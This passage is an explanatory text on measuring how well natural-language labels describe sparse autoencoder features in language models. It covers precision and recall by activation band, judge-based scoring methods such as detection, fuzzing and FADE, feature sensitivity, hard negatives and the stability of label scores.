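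We can also weight each firing by its strength:

(0.01 × 10 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 5 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1 × 0.35) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.53

The right figure depends on how people use the feature. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the feature is above zero, the relevant precision is 40%, and 60% of its alarms will be false. If the monitor uses only the top 1% of activations, the relevant precision is 98%, but it will miss most of the cases the feature detects. The weighted figure of 53% suits a summary of what the feature usually adds to the model's activations, since a firing at 10 adds ten times as much of the decoder direction as a firing at 1. An evaluation in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses a similar weighting to prioritize strong activations.

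If judges read 200 passages from each band, the estimated precision of 40% has a 95% interval of about six percentage points either way. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the weakest band. Reading 500 passages from that band and 50 from each of the others takes the same effort and narrows the interval to about four points either way.

Recall is much harder to estimate because the feature fires on very little text. Suppose it fires on 10,000 of 10 million tokens, and about 4,000 of those firings fit the label. Judges read 5,000 of the remaining tokens and find two that fit the label. That rate implies about 4,000 missed cases in total, so the estimated recall is 50%. But a count of two is so small that the 95% interval for recall runs from about 22% to 89%. Even if the judges had found no missed cases, a recall of 40% would still be plausible.

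Searching the non-firing text for likely cases, for example by keyword, finds more cases for the same effort. But it misses cases that don't contain the keyword, so it gives only an upper limit on recall.

### Early versions of the check

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues avoided the need for judges by picking features whose labels a formula could check. One feature in their small model had the label "Arabic script". They scored text by

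log(P(text | Arabic script) / P(text))

which is positive when the text is more typical of Arabic script than of the training data in general. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of tokens but 81% of the feature's firings. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its value was above 5.

The correlation between the feature's activity and the formula, which also accounts for missed cases, was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. A correlation combines precision and recall, so it can't show which of them is low. Individual examples showed that the feature sometimes missed the Arabic prefix for "the", where another Arabic feature fired instead.

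The formulas were sometimes wrong too. The DNA formula matched only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it missed "TGG AGT", which contains a space, although the feature correctly fired there. For base64, a way of writing data as text, the correlation between the formula and the feature was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mainly to the formula, which also matched hexadecimal strings that a different feature fired on.

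Most concepts have no formula. For a wider test, one author scored 412 activation bands from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were neurons. The bands were evenly spaced between zero and each feature's maximum activation. The stronger bands fitted the proposed interpretations better.

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well each firing matched the feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (clean match). The strongest firings of the four features tested matched their labels well, but the ratings fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transit infrastructure, such as tunnels and train lines, fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which holes to put something through. The researchers had chosen features with straightforward interpretations,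 so these ratings were probably higher than average.

Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about the weak firings because the strongest ones affect the model most. That is reasonable for any single firing, but weak firings can add up. In the worked example, the weakest 90% of firings account for 62% of the total activation. The rubric also applied only to text on which the feature fired, so it measured precision but not recall. They found recall, which they call sensitivity, harder to measure because generating text about a concept in an unbiased way is difficult.

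### Scoring labels for a whole dictionary

There are millions of features, so language models have to judge the labels. In the three most common scores, a judge model receives a label and some text and predicts how the feature behaves. The costs and agreement figures below come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The costs are for 100 texts per feature with a Llama model as judge, and agreement is the rank correlation between each score and people's ratings of 81 labels.

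| Score | What the judge predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with people | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the feature fires at each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 | Researchers often use few texts, chosen for strong activations |
| Detection | Whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage | $588 | 0.59 | The label may point to the wrong token |
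| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 | The label may name the right token but the wrong context |

Using detection and fuzzing together helps catch labelling errors that one of them alone would miss. For example, the label "the word 'the'" could do well on fuzzing for a feature that fires on "the" only in mathematics, but it should do worse on detection, because most passages contain "the".

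The same study tested each label on 100 passages where the feature fired, ten from each tenth of its firings ranked by strength, and 100 where it did not. Labels written from the whole range of firings covered weak firings better than labels written from top-activating examples, but they were worse at ruling out text where the feature did not fire, and some were too broad to be useful. Showing the labeller more varied examples can therefore turn a label that is too narrow into one that is too broad.

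A label can also get a high detection score when recall is very low, because the feature fires on half of the test passages but on almost none in ordinary text. If the judge says that a label applies to 90 of the 100 firing passages and 5 of the 100 non-firing ones, the accuracy is 92.5%. Now suppose the feature fires on one in 1,000 ordinary passages. At the same rates, the label would apply to 50,850 of a million ordinary passages, and the feature would fire on only 900 of those, a recall of less than 2%.

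### Text written for the test

Researchers can make up for the shortage of examples by having a model write text to fit the label, as He and colleagues did. Their labels for Llama 3.1 did fairly well on this test, but their labels for the larger Gemma-2-27B did worse. In the later of the two layers they tested, texts based on the default labels activated the feature above half its recorded maximum only 16% of the time, compared with 27% for texts based on their own labels.

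A combination of generated and natural text can help to identify what is wrong with a label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores:

- **Clarity** compares the feature's activations on texts written to fit the label with its activations on random text.
- **Responsiveness** makes the same comparison between natural texts that a judge says clearly contain the concept and those that don't.
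- **Purity** ranks those natural texts by activation and is high if the ones that contain the concept come first.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much steering increases output about the concept, so it tests the output role.

Clarity and responsiveness both use the formula

|2 P(a > b) − 1|

where a is the activation on a text with the concept and b is the activation on a text without it. If a is larger in 90% of pairs, the score is 0.8. If it is larger in half of them, the score is zero.

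One feature fired on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with two years of training under her belt", but was labelled "belt". Its clarity was low because generated texts about belts didn't activate it. Its responsiveness and purity were high, presumably because the strongly activating texts contained "belt" and few others did. A researcher who relied on natural text alone would have accepted a label that was much too broad. Another label correctly described its feature's main meaning and had high clarity, but its low purity showed that the feature had other meanings too.

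Puri and colleagues also found that a good simulation score does not guarantee purity. Among neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% of labels with the best simulation scores had slightly worse purity than the full sample. For SAE features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, default labels averaged 0.43 for clarity and 0.60 for purity in a dictionary of about 16,000 features. In a dictionary four times as large, the averages fell to 0.29 and 0.56. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the concepts harder to put into words.

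A drawback of these scores is that they leave out any natural text that the judge rates as only partly containing the concept. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on text about another San Francisco landmark, the judge might rate that text as partial, and it would then not affect the label's purity.

### Whether the label or the feature is at fault

When a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its label, the label may be too broad, or the feature may fire inconsistently. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these explanations by testing the feature without using its label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a feature fired and asked for ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activate it.

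The study covered 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most scored well, but of the 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. With only ten passages per feature, some would score low by chance. But if every feature had the dictionary's average sensitivity of about 0.86 and the passages were independent, we would expect only about ten of the 1,347 to score 0.5 or less.

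The new passages might not have been similar enough to the originals, so people compared 62 of the failures with the originals without knowing each passage's source. They rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from passages that activate the feature. Passages that did activate it got the same rating 83% of the time. This is good evidence that the features, not the model that wrote the passages, caused most of the failures.

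Rewording the label may not help much if the feature is insensitive. If a feature doesn't fire on half of the passages that look just like its own examples, any label that describes those examples in ordinary terms will have low recall. The problem also grows with dictionary size. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million.

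Early trials also produced evidence against the labels. When Tian and colleagues added the automatic labels to the writing model's instructions, the new passages became less likely to activate the features. They attribute this to overly general labels.

### Near misses and controlled rewording

Random text makes a poor set of counterexamples. Few random passages mention coffee or coffins, so the label "coffee" will seem to separate firing from non-firing text even if the feature actually responds to "coff". Hard negatives are passages chosen because they nearly fit the label, or because a rival label covers them. For this feature, four short phrases are enough to show the idea:

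| | With the token "coff" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| About coffee | "the new coffeeshop" | "a double espresso" |
| Not about coffee | "they lowered the coffin" | "they lowered the piano" |

If "coffee" is the right label, the feature should fire on the coffeeshop and espresso phrases. If "the token 'coff'" is right, it should fire on the coffeeshop and coffin phrases. Only the espresso and coffin phrases can distinguish the two labels, because under either one the feature should fire on the coffeeshop phrase and not on the piano phrase.

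*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested one feature on a series of cases. The feature fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on spelling mistakes in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs, which contain no typo. The researchers labelled the feature as representing a broad variety of errors in code. The tests support that label's general meaning but, as the researchers noted, don't show that the feature covers every kind of error.

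According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, SAEs contain clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts. Text that activates a feature's close neighbour but not the feature itself is therefore a useful near miss for testing whether the label is specific enough.

Controlled rewording changes one property of a passage and keeps the rest. A passage can be paraphrased to remove a word suspected of triggering the feature, or a new passage can use that word while discussing a different subject. The study of supposed reasoning features did both, and the Serbian study changed only the script. Small samples can be informative because each passage is compared with its own original. If a feature fires on 20 originals but not on 15 of their 20 paraphrases, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 51% to 91%, so the label is clearly missing something.

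These results shouldn't go into the overall estimate of precision or recall. They come from passages chosen because the label might fail on them, so their failure rate doesn't measure how often the label fails in ordinary text.

### Limits of these estimates

Some features fire too rarely to test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used 10 million tokens, on which about 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary never fired and about 30% fired no more than 200 times. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features in their largest dictionaries because they were rare or stopped firing when the passage was shortened. The published scores are therefore mostly for features that fire often and need little context.

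Judges also make mistakes. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o, the smaller model agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated as not containing the concept, 79% of those it had rated as clearly containing it, and only 45% of the partial cases. Even a much lower error rate can ruin an estimate of recall. If a judge wrongly applies the label to 1% of the 9.99 million non-firing tokens in the worked example, the roughly 100,000 false misses lower the estimated recall from 50% to about 4%. A second, more careful judge should therefore recheck every apparent miss.

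Human tags can sometimes replace the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where writers choose tags such as "baseball" without knowing anything about SAE features. They matched each feature to a tag using an adjusted version of the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The adjustment makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. If a feature fires on all citrus fruit, the label "lemons" with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1 would have an ordinary F1 score of 0.57. The method only works for concepts that people tag, and a tag describes a whole post rather than a token.

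The choice of text can change the label, as it did for the BERT neuron that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. One reason is that the top ten sentences in one collection may activate a neuron much less than the top ten in another. The activation ranges of the top ten sentences from any two collections overlapped only 38% of the time. It is therefore better to define the bands by the same activation values in every collection, and to report precision and recall separately for each.

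Scores for individual features can be unstable even when the average isn't. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated four kinds of label score while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

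A reliability of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and the paper treats anything below 0.5 as poor. For detection, rewording the labels gave reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models tested, while drawing a new random set of activating examples gave only 0.18 and 0.07. In most cases, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

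Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even though it agreed best with people in the earlier study. Both results can hold because a score can agree with people's ratings on one set of examples and still change when the examples do. Van der Ben and colleagues used only 320,000 tokens from each text collection, so larger samples might give steadier scores. Still, a score from a single draw is weak evidence about a particular label. The researchers recommend repeating the test with new draws and reporting the text collection, the sampling method, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability.

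Precision and recall, even when perfect, do not measure the feature's effect on the output. One of the features described earlier reliably detected the word "primary" but made the model write "school".

### Which test can expose which error

The table matches each kind of error to a test that can reveal it and to evidence that can easily hide it.

| Error in the label | Test that can expose it | Result to look for | Evidence that can hide it |
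|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | New text written to fit the label; judged non-firing text | The label applies but the feature is silent | Top-activating examples |
| Too narrow | Judged firings from every band | The feature fires on text outside the label | New text written to fit the label |
| Wrong | Both of the above, plus hard negatives | The feature follows a rival label | Steering on prompts about the labelled topic |
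| Mixed meanings left out | Judged firings from the weaker bands | The firings that don't fit share a second meaning | Top-activating examples |
| Drifting | Separate scores for each language or kind of text; controlled rewording | Precision or recall differs between them | One overall score |
| Wrong about effects | Interventions on varied prompts, with controls for strength and random directions | The output changes in a way the label doesn't predict | Any test of firings alone |

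We can apply this to one feature in Gemma-2-2B's attribution graph for the Dallas question. Its possible labels were "AssemblyCulture", "Texas", "Austin" and "government documents".

The graph uses the feature's value on a single prompt, so we first find the band that contains this value. If the bands were like those in the worked example, 98% of the strongest firings would concern Texas, but only 35% of the weakest would. A strong firing would then be good evidence that "Texas" fairly describes this node, even though the label's overall precision is only 40%. If the feature fired weakly, the evidence would be poor, even if the label fits the feature's top examples well.

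The next step is to test the feature on text for which the four labels give different predictions. A tick means the feature should fire if the label at the top of the column is right.

| Text | "Texas" | "Austin" | "government documents" | "AssemblyCulture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for Texas chilli | ✓ | | | |
| A list of music venues in Austin | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| The state budget of Ohio | | | ✓ | |
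| A software settings file that contains "AssemblyCulture" | | | | ✓ |

Each label predicts a different pattern of firing, so testing the feature on several examples of each kind of text should show which label fits best. If the feature fires on both a chilli recipe and a settings file, it may have two meanings, and judges should look for both among its weaker firings. Repeating the test in Spanish would show whether the pattern changes with the language.

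These tests could establish that "Texas" describes what makes the feature fire. Researchers would still need to test whether the feature then helps to produce "Austin", as the graph indicates, by suppressing it on this prompt and comparing the result with that of suppressing other features of similar strength.

Judging 600 passages where the feature fires and 5,000 where it doesn't would cost about 33 cents per feature at the detection prices given above, or about $16 for a graph with 50 features.
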